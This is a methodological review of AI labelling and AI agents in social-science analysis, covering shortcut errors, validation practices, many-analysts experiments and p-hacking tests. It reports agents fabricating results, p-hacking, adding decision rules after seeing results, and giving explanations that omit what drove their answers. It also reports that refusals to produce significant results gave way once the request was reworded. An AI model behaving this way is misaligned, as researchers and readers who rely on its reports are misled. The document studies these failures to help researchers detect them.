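In some prompts, Wang and Song warned that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". This threat raised one model's gap in occupation labels between famous and invented names from 17.0 to 25.7 points. Promising a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine" raised it to 29.3, while telling the model to hurry raised it only to 20.0. The other two models' gaps stayed at or near zero with every prompt.

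Unsurprisingly, a bonus for specific labels produces more of them. The threat is more worrying because a careful researcher might write something similar to encourage good work. Wang and Song's explanation is that the model took accuracy to mean truth about the person, for which its memory is an excellent source. About 98 percent of the unsupported labels were still true under the threat. They recommend defining accuracy in the prompt as agreement with the text, which seems sensible, but they didn't test whether a threat worded that way would be harmless.

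### Why ordinary checks miss the error

Checking labels against an outside record makes this problem worse. Wikidata would confirm 354 of Luna's 359 labels, so the researcher would conclude that the model was doing very well.

Human coders may not catch these labels if they know the same facts as the model. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer showed ten coders statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with party names attached at random. Attaching the Greens' name made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with older models from OpenAI and Meta, the effect was about 46 points. The names of the two centrist parties also changed the models' labels, but not the human coders'. Hiding names from the coders who prepare a validation sample would remove much of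 this problem.

Wang and Song add that random samples rarely include short, uninformative texts about famous people. If one article in 100 is of this kind and the model takes a shortcut in 17 percent of them, a sample of 200 articles has only about a 29 percent chance of containing at least one such error. Errors this rare hardly change an overall percentage, but they matter more when a study compares a small group of famous people with everyone else. In that case, the researcher should specifically sample uninformative texts about the famous group. A sample of 50 would almost certainly contain at least one error.

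Reading the model's explanations is also a weak check. Luna's explanation for one label was that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer", although the text didn't identify her as anything. Anyone who read only the explanation would probably believe it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred answers that the prompt attributed to a human, but their explanations almost never mentioned the attribution.

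### Tests with a known answer

A researcher can test for shortcuts before labelling the real corpus. One way is to take 50 articles that state a person's occupation, delete the words that reveal it, and leave the name. Every label should change to "cannot determine". The edited articles keep most of the untidiness of real ones, which invented texts lack. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial that uses invented clinical notes, warns that its scores validate the workflow and don't estimate how well a model would do on real records.

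The same approach can test whether a model follows the codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) added a rule that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a remark about elephants to the documents. The label should change only when both the rule and the remark are present. To pass, a model had to be right in all four combinations of having or not having the rule and the remark. The two small models tested did poorly.

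Some tests can detect labeling errors without knowledge of the correct labels. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order of the categories in a codebook for political events without changing any definition. Labels from four small models changed in 21.2 percent of cases. If only one category fits each case, at least one of the two labels must be wrong wherever they differ.

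### Reminders and "cannot determine"

Wang and Song offered "cannot determine" in every version of the labelling task, so their experiment can't measure how much the option helps. The option is necessary because a text that doesn't contain the answer would otherwise have no valid label. But even with the option and an instruction to use only the text, Luna gave some labels that the text didn't support.

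A similar instruction worked much better in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot by Mohammadi (2026). Two other models received reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71 percent of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B for 90 percent. When Mohammadi told them to answer only from the material and admit any gaps, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent.

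The instruction was less effective against exaggeration. For example, the material might state that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, and the model would answer that the required score is 6.5. One model checked the answers on the parts that the material covered and found such exaggerations in 2 percent of Claude's and 8 percent of Llama's. A stronger model checked the same answers and found them in 17 percent of Claude's and 19 percent of Llama's.

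In their own reminder, Wang and Song told the model that the person might share a name with a public figure and added, "They are not that figure". This removed Luna's shortcuts for occupation, age and country but made Luna too cautious about gender. Accuracy fell from 85.9 to 77.7 percent on texts where pronouns made the gender clear.

A bigger drawback is that the reminder would be false in most real studies. In a corpus of news about Congress, for example, the Bernie Sanders in the article is the senator. A researcher could instead tell the model to ignore any information about the person from outside the article, but Wang and Song didn't test that wording.

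### Masking names

Name masking, which replaces each name with a placeholder, also reduced Luna's shortcuts to zero. It raised accuracy on gender to 100 percent for all three models, because they had to rely on the pronouns instead of guessing from the first name.

Masking is harder in longer texts. If every name becomes PERSON, a sentence such as "PERSON said that PERSON was responsible" no longer shows who blamed whom. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a study of evasive answers in political interviews, describes a version with numbered placeholders that distinguish one person from another. Software also misses names. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a tool left 10 to 13 percent of mentions of people, places and other named things unmasked.

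Even perfect masking may not hide who the text is about. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) removed company names from news stories and asked models to pick the company from four candidates. Commercial models chose correctly in 62 to 74 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for a baseline that didn't use the text. Recognising a company doesn't prove that a model will use what it remembers. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither masking nor instructions stopped models from recalling past economic data.

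Masking can also remove information the model needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees, which is a bad sign at a failing retailer but may be good management at a profitable technology company. They had GPT-4o mini predict credit downgrades from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes, but its predictions were still worse when names and numbers were masked. This loss matters if the codebook allows coders to use background knowledge to interpret a statement, and matters much less if they may record only what the text states.

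A compromise is to label each text twice, with and without names, and examine the cases where the labels differ. In Wang and Song's data, this flagged 12.5 percent of Luna's labels, and using the label made without names in those cases raised accuracy from 96.5 to 99.9 percent. The method doubles the number of requests but adds little cost. At the price of 20 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words) reported in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), Luna could process 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each a second time for about $2, plus the cost of its answers.

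### One model out of three

Luna was the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5.6. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI had already released its successor, GPT-6 Luna, in September. Wang and Song didn't test the successor or the larger versions of GPT-5.6, so it isn't clear whether this behavior is common in OpenAI's models or specific to this one. The perfect scores of Claude and Gemini show that a model can leave the gaps empty even when it can identify almost all of these people.

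Those scores come from very short texts with one answer per prompt. A long article contains many more vague hints about a person's job or age, and a model might use memorized facts to turn a hint into a label. Wang and Song also counted a shortcut only when the label exactly matched Wikidata, so their count would have missed an unsupported label based on a slightly different memorized version of a person's career.

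## How 27 papers in leading journals checked their AI labels

Researchers can catch many of the errors described so far before publication, often with checks that social scientists have used for decades. *Validating LLMs in social science*, by Meera Desai, Dallas Card and Abigail Jacobs, examined how often researchers run such checks in papers from eight leading journals. The three downloaded 2,143 articles published between 2022 and September 2025 and kept those containing a term such as "GPT", "Llama" or "language model". Two people then picked out the papers in which researchers had prompted a language model to produce a category or number for a social concept, such as emotion or ideology.

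That left 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. In 47, the model labelled existing material, and in the other three it simulated people answering a survey. One paper contained ten tasks, so one team's habits can noticeably shift the totals.

The 2,143 downloaded articles come from only five of the journals. Desai and colleagues searched the other three, all in sociology, through the journals' websites and found no qualifying papers. The downloads included appendices, which a website's search may not cover, so the team could have missed a sociology paper that mentioned its model only in an appendix.

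One of the three authors and a research assistant each coded about half of the papers, and the author then reviewed the assistant's half. The authors don't report intercoder reliability, although they criticise other researchers for leaving it out. A few of their totals disagree slightly. For example, the most common kind of validation was used in 39 tasks according to the text and 38 according to a chart. These differences are too small to affect the findings, and the codes are public, so anyone could recode the 27 papers.

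### Concepts without definitions

In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and didn't define it. One prompt was "Is the following post offensive?" with instructions to answer 1 or 0. Seven tasks used a general, dictionary-style definition. Only four used detailed criteria. In one of these, the task was to find posts in which Americans express solidarity with their own party, and the criteria included praise for the party's achievements but excluded posts aimed at opponents.

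This three-level scheme comes from *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), which compares four established codebooks for protests. The codebooks differ on the minimum number of participants (one requires three, another sets no minimum) and on whether labour strikes count. The right label for a news report of angry young people smashing shop windows depends on the codebook.

Human coders labeling protests tend to ask whether strikes count, which forces the researcher to decide. A language model given only the word "protest" will usually return a plausible label with no sign that the definition is unclear, which Halterman and Keith call failing silently.

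### Replies and refusals

A model outputs text, which a script usually has to convert into a label. Researchers explained how they did this for only six tasks. The conversion can go wrong in simple ways, such as when a script that searches for "offensive" also matches "not offensive".

For 21 tasks, the researchers explained how they handled cases where the model gave no usable answer. One team discarded posts that set off a content filter, and another repeated the question until the model gave a number. Discarding posts is harmless only if they resemble the rest. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, including 100 offensive ones, and the filter blocks 40 of the first group's offensive posts and 10 of the second's. Even if the model labels every remaining post correctly, the measured rates of offensive posts will be 6.3 percent (60 out of 960) for the first group and 9.1 percent (90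 out of 990) for the second.

### One kind of evidence

Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks in six papers. Five of these tasks supplied data for a paper's main analysis. In another paper, a model labelled headlines for four concepts, but the researchers validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question, evidently because they thought the other three mattered less.

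Most of the remaining checks compared the model's labels with another set of labels for the same concept (convergent validity). Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence.

For 30 tasks, the researchers compared the AI labels with human labels, but for six of these they gave no figure for how well the human coders agreed. For 16 tasks, some of which also had human labels, they compared the AI labels with the output of other software. Eight of the 16 used ready-made tools such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and for six of those eight the researchers mostly assumed that the tool worked on their texts. If a word list counts "killer" as negative, a model that correctly labels "killer app" as positive will be marked wrong.

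Researchers often reported a correlation, which can miss a constant error. If a model rates every post two points too high, its ratings still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. This error doesn't affect comparisons between two groups, but it makes the average rating two points too high.

### What 50 posts can show

One study compared the model's labels with human ones for just 50 of 68,000 posts. If the model was right on 45 of those, its accuracy on the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent, leaving about 3,000 to 14,500 posts mislabeled.

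The uncertainty depends mainly on how many posts the researcher checks, so checking fifty would give almost the same range for a collection of 5,000.

| Posts hand-coded at random | 95% interval if the model is right on 90% | Expected posts from a category that makes up 2% | Chance of finding none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 79–96% | 1 | 36% |
| 200 | 85–93% | 4 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 20 | almost 0 |

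Rare categories are the bigger problem. A sample of 50 posts would contain, on average, one example of a category that makes up 2 percent of the collection. A model that never recognised that category but labelled everything else correctly would still be about 98 percent accurate.

The researcher can check the labels more efficiently by sampling the posts the model put in the category separately from those it left out. Reading 100 of the posts it put in gives a reasonable idea of how many are wrong. Missed posts are harder to find. If the researcher reads 300 of the posts left out and finds no mistakes, 1 percent of them could still belong in the category. That would be about 670 posts, nearly half of a category of only about 1,360. The researcher can get a more precise estimate by reading more of the left-out posts that contain words suggesting they belong, as long as the calculation allows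 for their higher chance of selection.

### Giving a model the codebook

Pasting the codebook into a vague prompt can make it more specific, but Desai and colleagues warn that detailed definitions can sometimes lower a model's performance, citing the study by Halterman and Keith. The experiment behind this warning is weak evidence against detailed instructions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan with different parts of the codebook removed. It did better with the category names alone than with names and definitions, but the definitions were mostly single sentences. It did best with the full codebook, which added clarifications and examples.

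Even then, its F1 score was only 0.53 out of 1. It also failed to follow explicit rules. For example, it labeled a party manifesto sentence supporting education funding as welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

Newer models seem to use definitions better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three political scientists clarified a vague codebook, and their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models also moved closer to the human labels, but two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models on five collections of toxic comments and found that changing the definition's wording affected performance more than changing the model. Most errors persisted, though, even when the prompt contained a suitable definition and worked examples.

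A researcher who revises the definitions in a codebook also needs to relabel the examples given to the model. Li and colleagues swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" and gave Mistral-7B similar reports as examples, with their old labels. Its F1 score under the new definitions was 0.37, but it rose to 0.74 when the examples had the new labels.

The codebook itself may be incomplete without its users noticing. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for deciding whether politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled many borderline cases in conversation without adding the answers to the codebook, so a model given that codebook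 couldn't apply them.

Desai and colleagues conclude that a precise definition doesn't always have to go in the prompt, because its main purpose is to give researchers something to check the labels against. This is sensible if the people who code the sample use the full definition. The researcher can then try prompts with and without the definition and keep the one whose labels match the human labels better.

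### Steps in current guides

Recent guides largely agree on how to validate a model's labels:

1. Write the definition first and code some texts by hand. Desai and colleagues think researchers should do some of this themselves, because difficult cases show where the concept is unclear.
2. Decide in advance how much agreement is enough for the planned analysis. Fang and colleagues warn that otherwise researchers may keep adjusting the prompt to suit the test texts. They also advise against expecting near-perfect agreement from a model if human coders agree only moderately.
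3. Have at least two trained people code a sample independently and report their agreement, corrected for chance. The sample should include enough texts from every category and from every group in the comparison.
4. Revise the prompt using some of the hand-coded texts and keep the rest for a final test. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people revised prompts without any hand-coded texts to measure their progress. Only nine improved the model's accuracy.
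5. Find out why the labels differ. Tai and Li read five to ten texts for each major type of confusion. The model may have broken a clear rule, the human label may be wrong, the rule may be badly worded, or the codebook may need a decision that nobody has made. Rewording the rule is the right response only in the third case.
6. Repeat the analysis with different prompts, as *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research* recommends, and publish the details of each version.

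Some researchers doubt that human labels should be the standard. Across 14 tasks in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, all but the weakest models agreed with the human coders about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the people did. But these coders didn't discuss difficult cases, so that they would have the same information as the models. The credit-claiming example suggests that coders who train together can do considerably better.

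### Checking labels without human ones

In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, Hansen (2026) proposes a check that needs no human labels. If a model labels a paragraph from a bank's annual report "negative", for example, it then writes 100 negative paragraphs on the same subject. Software measures how close these are in meaning to the original and to one another. Comparing the generated paragraphs with one another shows how much similarity to expect if the label is right. The label fails if the original's similarity to them falls in the bottom 5 percent of that range.

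Two other tests must succeed first. The model must give its own paragraphs the intended label at least 90 percent of the time, and paragraphs written for different labels must be clearly distinguishable.

Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" passed for all five sample texts, though the bank paragraph passed only narrowly, scoring 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. On a five-point scale, the model correctly identified its own "mostly negative" texts only 5 to 7 percent of the time, a sign that the scale was too fine. The check also showed that the model had wrongly labelled the bank paragraph as discussing investments.

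One objection is that this check uses the model to test its own labels. Hansen concedes that it would miss one kind of error, in which the model swaps positive and negative both when reading and when writing. That is unlikely, but the check could also miss an ordinary misunderstanding. For example, a model might treat all bad news about AI as hostile to AI. It would then label a sober report about a bank's job cuts "hostile", write similar reports when asked for hostile articles, and label those hostile too.

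Hansen's own defence of the method makes this more plausible. She argues that testing a model's labels through its writing is fair because the model uses the same learned representations for both. If so, a misunderstanding in those representations would affect both the labels and the writing.

The comparison with human labels doesn't establish whether the model or the humans were right. In two sets of 100 sentences from financial news, the model disagreed with the human label 36 times, and the human label was "neutral" each time. Many of the model's labels passed the check, including about half of the "positive" ones. Hansen interprets some of these as cases where the model's label reflected information relevant to investors that people had missed. But a model that labels sentences "positive" too readily would produce the same result. Checking whether share prices moved after the news would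 be a more independent test.

The method is best used as a cheap way to find bad scales and unclear categories before paying people to code a sample. It has limits even for that, because a model that can recognise hate speech may refuse to write any.

### What the journals accepted

Researchers published the prompt for 45 of the 50 tasks and named the model for 48, though often only as "ChatGPT", which doesn't identify the version. For 26 tasks, they reported the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Reviewers may have asked for some of these details, but the journals did not consistently require a definition, a second kind of evidence or, in some cases, any validation of the labels. Some researchers may have run checks they didn't report. Desai and colleagues didn't repeat the tasks, so their study can't show how many of the papers' findings are wrong.

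They want journals to require disclosure of prompts, as is normal for survey questions, along with a definition and several kinds of validation. In 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published seven of the 27 papers, released a reporting checklist for language models in behavioural science. Better reporting lets a reviewer see that a team checked 50 of 68,000 posts, but the reviewer still has to ask whether 50 was enough.

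## Many AI agents given the same data and question

Even with perfect labels, a researcher still has to choose an analysis. Suppose party A's papers published 500 articles on AI last year, 100 of them hostile, and 1,000 this year, 150 of them hostile. The number of hostile articles rose by half, but their share fell from 20 to 15 percent. If the researcher asks an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out many steps itself) whether the papers have become more hostile, the agent has to pick one of these measures. It will make dozens of similar choices and may mention few of them in its report.

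### The many-analysts design

Social scientists measure how much such choices matter with many-analysts studies, in which independent teams get the same data and question and each does the analysis it thinks best. In a well-known example, 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*.

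Since the teams all had the same data, luck in sampling can't explain why they disagreed. An ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across new samples, while disagreement between teams measures how much it varies across analysts working on the same sample. A finance study with 164 teams called this second kind of variation "nonstandard error" and found that it was about as large as the ordinary kind. Nonstandard error shows how much the answer depends on choices that the question leaves open. All the teams may have made the same mistake, so their estimates can be close together and still be far from the truth.

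Such studies are rare because they take a lot of work. The 164 teams put in an estimated 27 person-years. Agents can do something similar in about a day. Several groups of researchers tried this in 2026, mostly with numerical data such as share trades and survey answers.

### Ten years of trades in one fund

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents had to say whether six features of the market had changed, and by how much a year. A hundred copies ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the larger Opus 4.6. Each worked in a sealed workspace, because agents in a trial run had been able to read one another's reports.

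| Feature of the market | Middle half of the estimates, percent a year | Main source of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | −0.7 to +1.7 | Which measure of efficiency |
| Quoted spread (best selling price minus best buying price) | −6.6 to −6.2 | Form of the regression |
| Realised spread (dealers' gross profit) | +2.3 to +7.6 | How to weight the trades |
| Trading volume | −4.6 to +6.1 | Dollars or shares |
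| Volatility | +3.0 to +3.5 | Form of the regression |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −13.2 to −2.9 | Which measure of impact |

The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen at nearly the same rate. The instructions did not define "daily trading volume". Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6 percent a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of almost 5 percent. Agents within each group agreed almost perfectly. Both findings can be true, because the fund's price rose so much that fewer shares were worth more dollars.

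A later version of the work, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), compares the width of that middle half with the standard error that a typical agent reported. The width was between 0.6 and 15 times the standard error, and more than 3 times for four of the six questions. A reader who relied on a single agent's standard error would usually have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

### Defensible differences and errors

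Neither group made a mistake about trading volume. O'Donovan (2026) discussed a related experiment in slides on the paper *AI "Errors"* and proposed distinguishing errors from divergences. Errors include wrong units, faulty code and methods that can't answer the question. Divergences are reasonable choices that differ from what most people would do.

Agents also make real errors. In pilot runs for their experiment, Bertran and colleagues saw some agents write confident reports about results they had made up. Others repeated the published findings on football referees from memory without analysing the data. These errors can be corrected, and anyone who compares the report with the code and its output can find them.

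When agents choose different measures, the researcher has to pick one based on what the study is for, since there is no error to correct. Someone who wants to know how much money changes hands needs a measure in dollars. A vote among the agents would be a poor way to decide, because the result depends on which models take part. Half of the Sonnet agents chose dollars, compared with 80 percent of the Opus agents. For market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents chose one measure and every Opus agent chose another, so a researcher who uses only one of these models might never learn that there was a choice.

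### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then had two AI reviewers, one running on each model, criticise every report, and let the agents revise their work. Forty-four percent of the agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point, but about as many moved away from the middle as towards it, and the spread of estimates stayed almost the same.

Next, each agent saw the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest, which had much more effect. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact, and 99 percent of the agents ended up using it, which shrank the spread by 80 percent. The five reports were divided on trading volume, and the agents' switching between measures was close to random. Seventy-eight of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. On market efficiency, the spread more than doubled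 because the reports introduced a new version of one measure and only some agents adopted it.

Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding and conclude that the final estimates were more uniform but no more correct. The reviewers may also have favoured reports with the analytical choices their own models tend to make. Human teams in the 164-team study also converged, by 47 percent over four rounds, though they were mostly testing other hypotheses on another market. Agreement reached after everyone has read the same five reports is weaker evidence than agreement reached independently.

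### Stable estimates and changing verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits, a question 73 human teams had already tackled. They ran Claude Code (on Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (on GPT 5.5) 20 times each on the same international survey data, and compared them with 20 of the human teams, drawn at random.

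Claude Code estimated about 53 statistical models per run, Codex 18 and the human teams 16. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the methodological diversity of people and that Claude Code exceeds it. That conclusion fits the number of models each tried, but by another of the study's measures, Codex's models were much more uniform than people's, and Claude Code's were about as varied as people's. This measure was how many choices any two models had in common, on a scale where 1 means identical. The median was 0.70 for pairs of Codex models and about 0.45 for both people and Claude Code.

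The estimates were broadly similar, and in all three groups most could not be distinguished from zero. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in two of its 20 runs and Codex in three, while eight of 72 human teams did so.

Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt. Telling the agents to act as a researcher who believed the hypothesis barely moved the average estimate, and the verdicts changed no more than would be expected by chance. When the prompt asked for whichever defensible results best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support far more often, in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates had hardly changed. Codex declared support in five runs, up from three.

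Claude Code could reach a different verdict without producing different estimates. Even with the neutral prompt, about 19 percent of its estimates, or roughly ten per run, were significant in the expected direction, and it could base its conclusion on those. It was more or less doing what the prompt asked, so this isn't evidence that it deceived its user, but a reader who sees the conclusion without the prompt could be misled.

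### Pressure for a significant result

Asher and colleagues tested the same two products under several kinds of pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026). Across 640 runs, the agents analysed data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents refused when the prompt asked outright for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But they did search through many analyses and report inflated effects when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty.

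The effects grew more when the research design left the analyst more freedom. In a randomised experiment, the analyst mostly compares two groups. A study of existing differences between counties, for example, requires decisions about which counties to include and which other differences to adjust for, and each decision adds to the analyses an agent can try. The refusals are a weak safeguard because they depended on how the request was worded, and a well-meaning researcher might ask for a range of analyses without realising that the agent will look for the largest effect.

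Bertran and colleagues also ran four models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets and found that the instructions in a prompt affected the results more than whether it called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, which made a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that most strongly encouraged a search for support. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected over half of the runs whose prompts encouraged such a search, compared with about 22 percent of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

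*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reached a different result about opinions. Giving agents different personas was enough to produce opposing conclusions, and on an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72 percent of the gap between teams with different ideologies. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration prompt with a neutral one, a smaller contrast than between opposite beliefs. The gap they measured between anti-immigration and neutral human teams was also tiny, about 0.012 standard deviations, so 20 runs may have been too few to detect a similar gap among agents. It seems safest to assume that a stated opinion can affect the analysis, though less reliably than an instruction.

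Pressure in the opposite direction, to be critical, can also distort a report. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of results and asked it to interpret them. When told to be as critical as possible, it cast unjustified doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports. Another model judged the reports, and all 30 concerned the same invented results, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, a researcher who asks a second agent to criticize a study harshly should expect it to find objections whether or not the study is sound.

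### From numbers to texts

The choice of measure should also matter for text, probably even more than it does for trading data. "Trading volume" has two or three standard meanings, whereas each codebook defines "hostility to AI" differently. An agent working on a corpus would choose the definition, the labelling prompt and the labelling model before making any of the choices that Gao and Xiao studied. In the earlier replication of 37 labelling tasks, the choice of prompt and model alone could reverse a conclusion.

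The gap between estimates and verdicts should also appear in studies of text collections, since the agent writes its conclusion the same way whatever data the numbers came from.

The estimates are much less certain to be stable in a corpus study. In the immigration study, the survey respondents had answered years earlier, and no agent could change their answers. Here the agent produces the data itself by labelling the texts. If it rewrites the labelling prompt after seeing a disappointing result, the new labels may give a different estimate, and the agent can describe the change in its report as an improvement to the codebook. A researcher can prevent this by freezing the labels and validating them against a hand-coded sample before the agent learns which party's papers published each article.

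### Who writes the decision rule

Pre-registration means fixing and recording the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. Agents seem well suited to it because they readily write detailed plans. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained a rule for deciding the verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing rules, since only eight plans had one when the prompt asked for supportive results. Their counts suggest this is only part of the explanation. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. With the other prompt, 18 runs supported it and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it too. Some of those rules were easier to satisfy, and one agent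 added its rule after it had the results.

So the researcher should write the rule for reaching a verdict, and a short script should apply it. For the newspapers, the rule might be that party B's press counts as more hostile only if its share of hostile articles is higher and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The agent can then explain the verdict but not change it.

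The rest of the plan should be code as far as possible, because a description in words leaves too many choices open. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 published estimates from a description of the methods, the agents got the sign and significance right for 69 to 78 percent of them but matched almost none exactly. Details missing from the description included how to treat people who had refused to state their income. With the original code, the agents matched all but one estimate, which contained a misprint.

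The researcher should file the plan before giving the agent access to the outcomes. A typical agent in Gao and Xiao's experiment finished its first analysis in 53 minutes, so an agent could easily run everything and write the "plan" afterwards. The researcher should later compare the plan with the log of what the agent ran. Claude Code's plans for the immigration study implied about 20 models per run, but it estimated 53 models. Extra models are fine as long as the report identifies them.

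### Running the agent on noise

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a simpler test. He simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six kinds of behaviour, all random, and asked Claude Code whether the data contained any interesting patterns. It reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When he asked whether the analysis was robust, it withdrew the finding, because it had run about 25 tests and one such result could easily be due to chance.

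In a new session with the same data, the agent reported different findings. It claimed that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, and suggested that women might define leisure more broadly. It also reported that more screen time went with less walking among the young and more walking among the old, and explained that too. Any reader could have explained the opposite pattern equally well.

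The p-value for the difference between men and women was 0.0001. Multiplying it by 25, the simplest correction for 25 tests, gives 0.0025, which is still significant, so the usual correction would not have caught this false finding. Kucharski knew it was false because he had made the data himself. The agent may have run many more than 25 tests or used one that didn't suit the data, or Kucharski may have been unlucky.

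One person's experience with two sessions can't show how often this happens, and asking for "interesting patterns" encourages the agent to search for them. But the idea makes a good control. The newspaper researcher could shuffle the party labels among the newspapers in the real corpus and give the agent this version with the usual instructions. Shuffling the labels by newspaper is better than shuffling them by article, because articles from the same paper resemble one another. Any difference the agent then finds between the parties is due to chance or to its search.

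With 20 shuffled copies, a sound procedure should produce a significant difference about once. It would produce four or more less than 2 percent of the time, so a researcher who saw that many would have good reason to distrust the procedure. The control costs around $60, based on the median cost of about $3 for a first analysis in Gao and Xiao's experiment.

Shuffling can't detect differential error in the labels, because it spreads the model's mistakes over both groups. The agent would pass the test and then report a false difference in the real data, so the researcher still needs a hand-coded sample.

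### Reporting every run

The same $60 would pay for 20 runs on the real data. Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to report the full range of results from many defensible analyses, along with the exact prompts. Checking a single report is not enough, because somebody could have picked that reasonable analysis from 20. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, 86 percent of the agents' reports passed an AI review of their methods and 78 percent satisfied a majority of human experts, even though the reports contradicted one another.

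A range of results still needs interpretation, and *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, predicts that this problem will become more pressing. An average would be useless if some runs measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares. Grouping the runs by the choice that separates them and reporting each group's result is more informative. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) proposes judging the validity of each choice across all the runs, which would also reveal a bad choice that keeps recurring.

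When all the runs agree, the researcher learns that the answer doesn't depend on the choices that this agent tends to vary. That is useful, but it's much less than 20 independent confirmations. O'Donovan compares repeated runs of one model to a single judge who gives somewhat different sentences on different days. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth is

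effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two runs. If ρ is 0.5, 20 runs are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 150 runs are worth 2.0. Nobody knows the true correlation for these agents, but it is unlikely to be small, and the same caution applies to any safety assessment that relies on many copies of one model.

Gao and Xiao's agents show that copies can share both methods and omissions. All 150 estimated the changes by fitting a trend line, although most of the human teams in the 164-team study had used other methods. An example in the agents' instructions may have nudged them towards this choice, but nothing similar explains two omissions. Measuring the realised spread and price impact requires working out whether a buyer or a seller started each trade. The standard method for this is known to do poorly for a fund that trades as fast as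 SPY, but no agent tested how well it had worked. The realised spread and price impact should also add up to roughly the total cost of trading, and no agent checked whether they did.

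## An AI-made research paper checked against one made by hand

In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, asked Claude Code to repeat a paper he had co-written in 2020 and extend it to the elections held since. Claude Code had to find part of the data itself, unlike the agents that analysed ten years of share trades, which received their data ready-made. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then did the same extension by hand.

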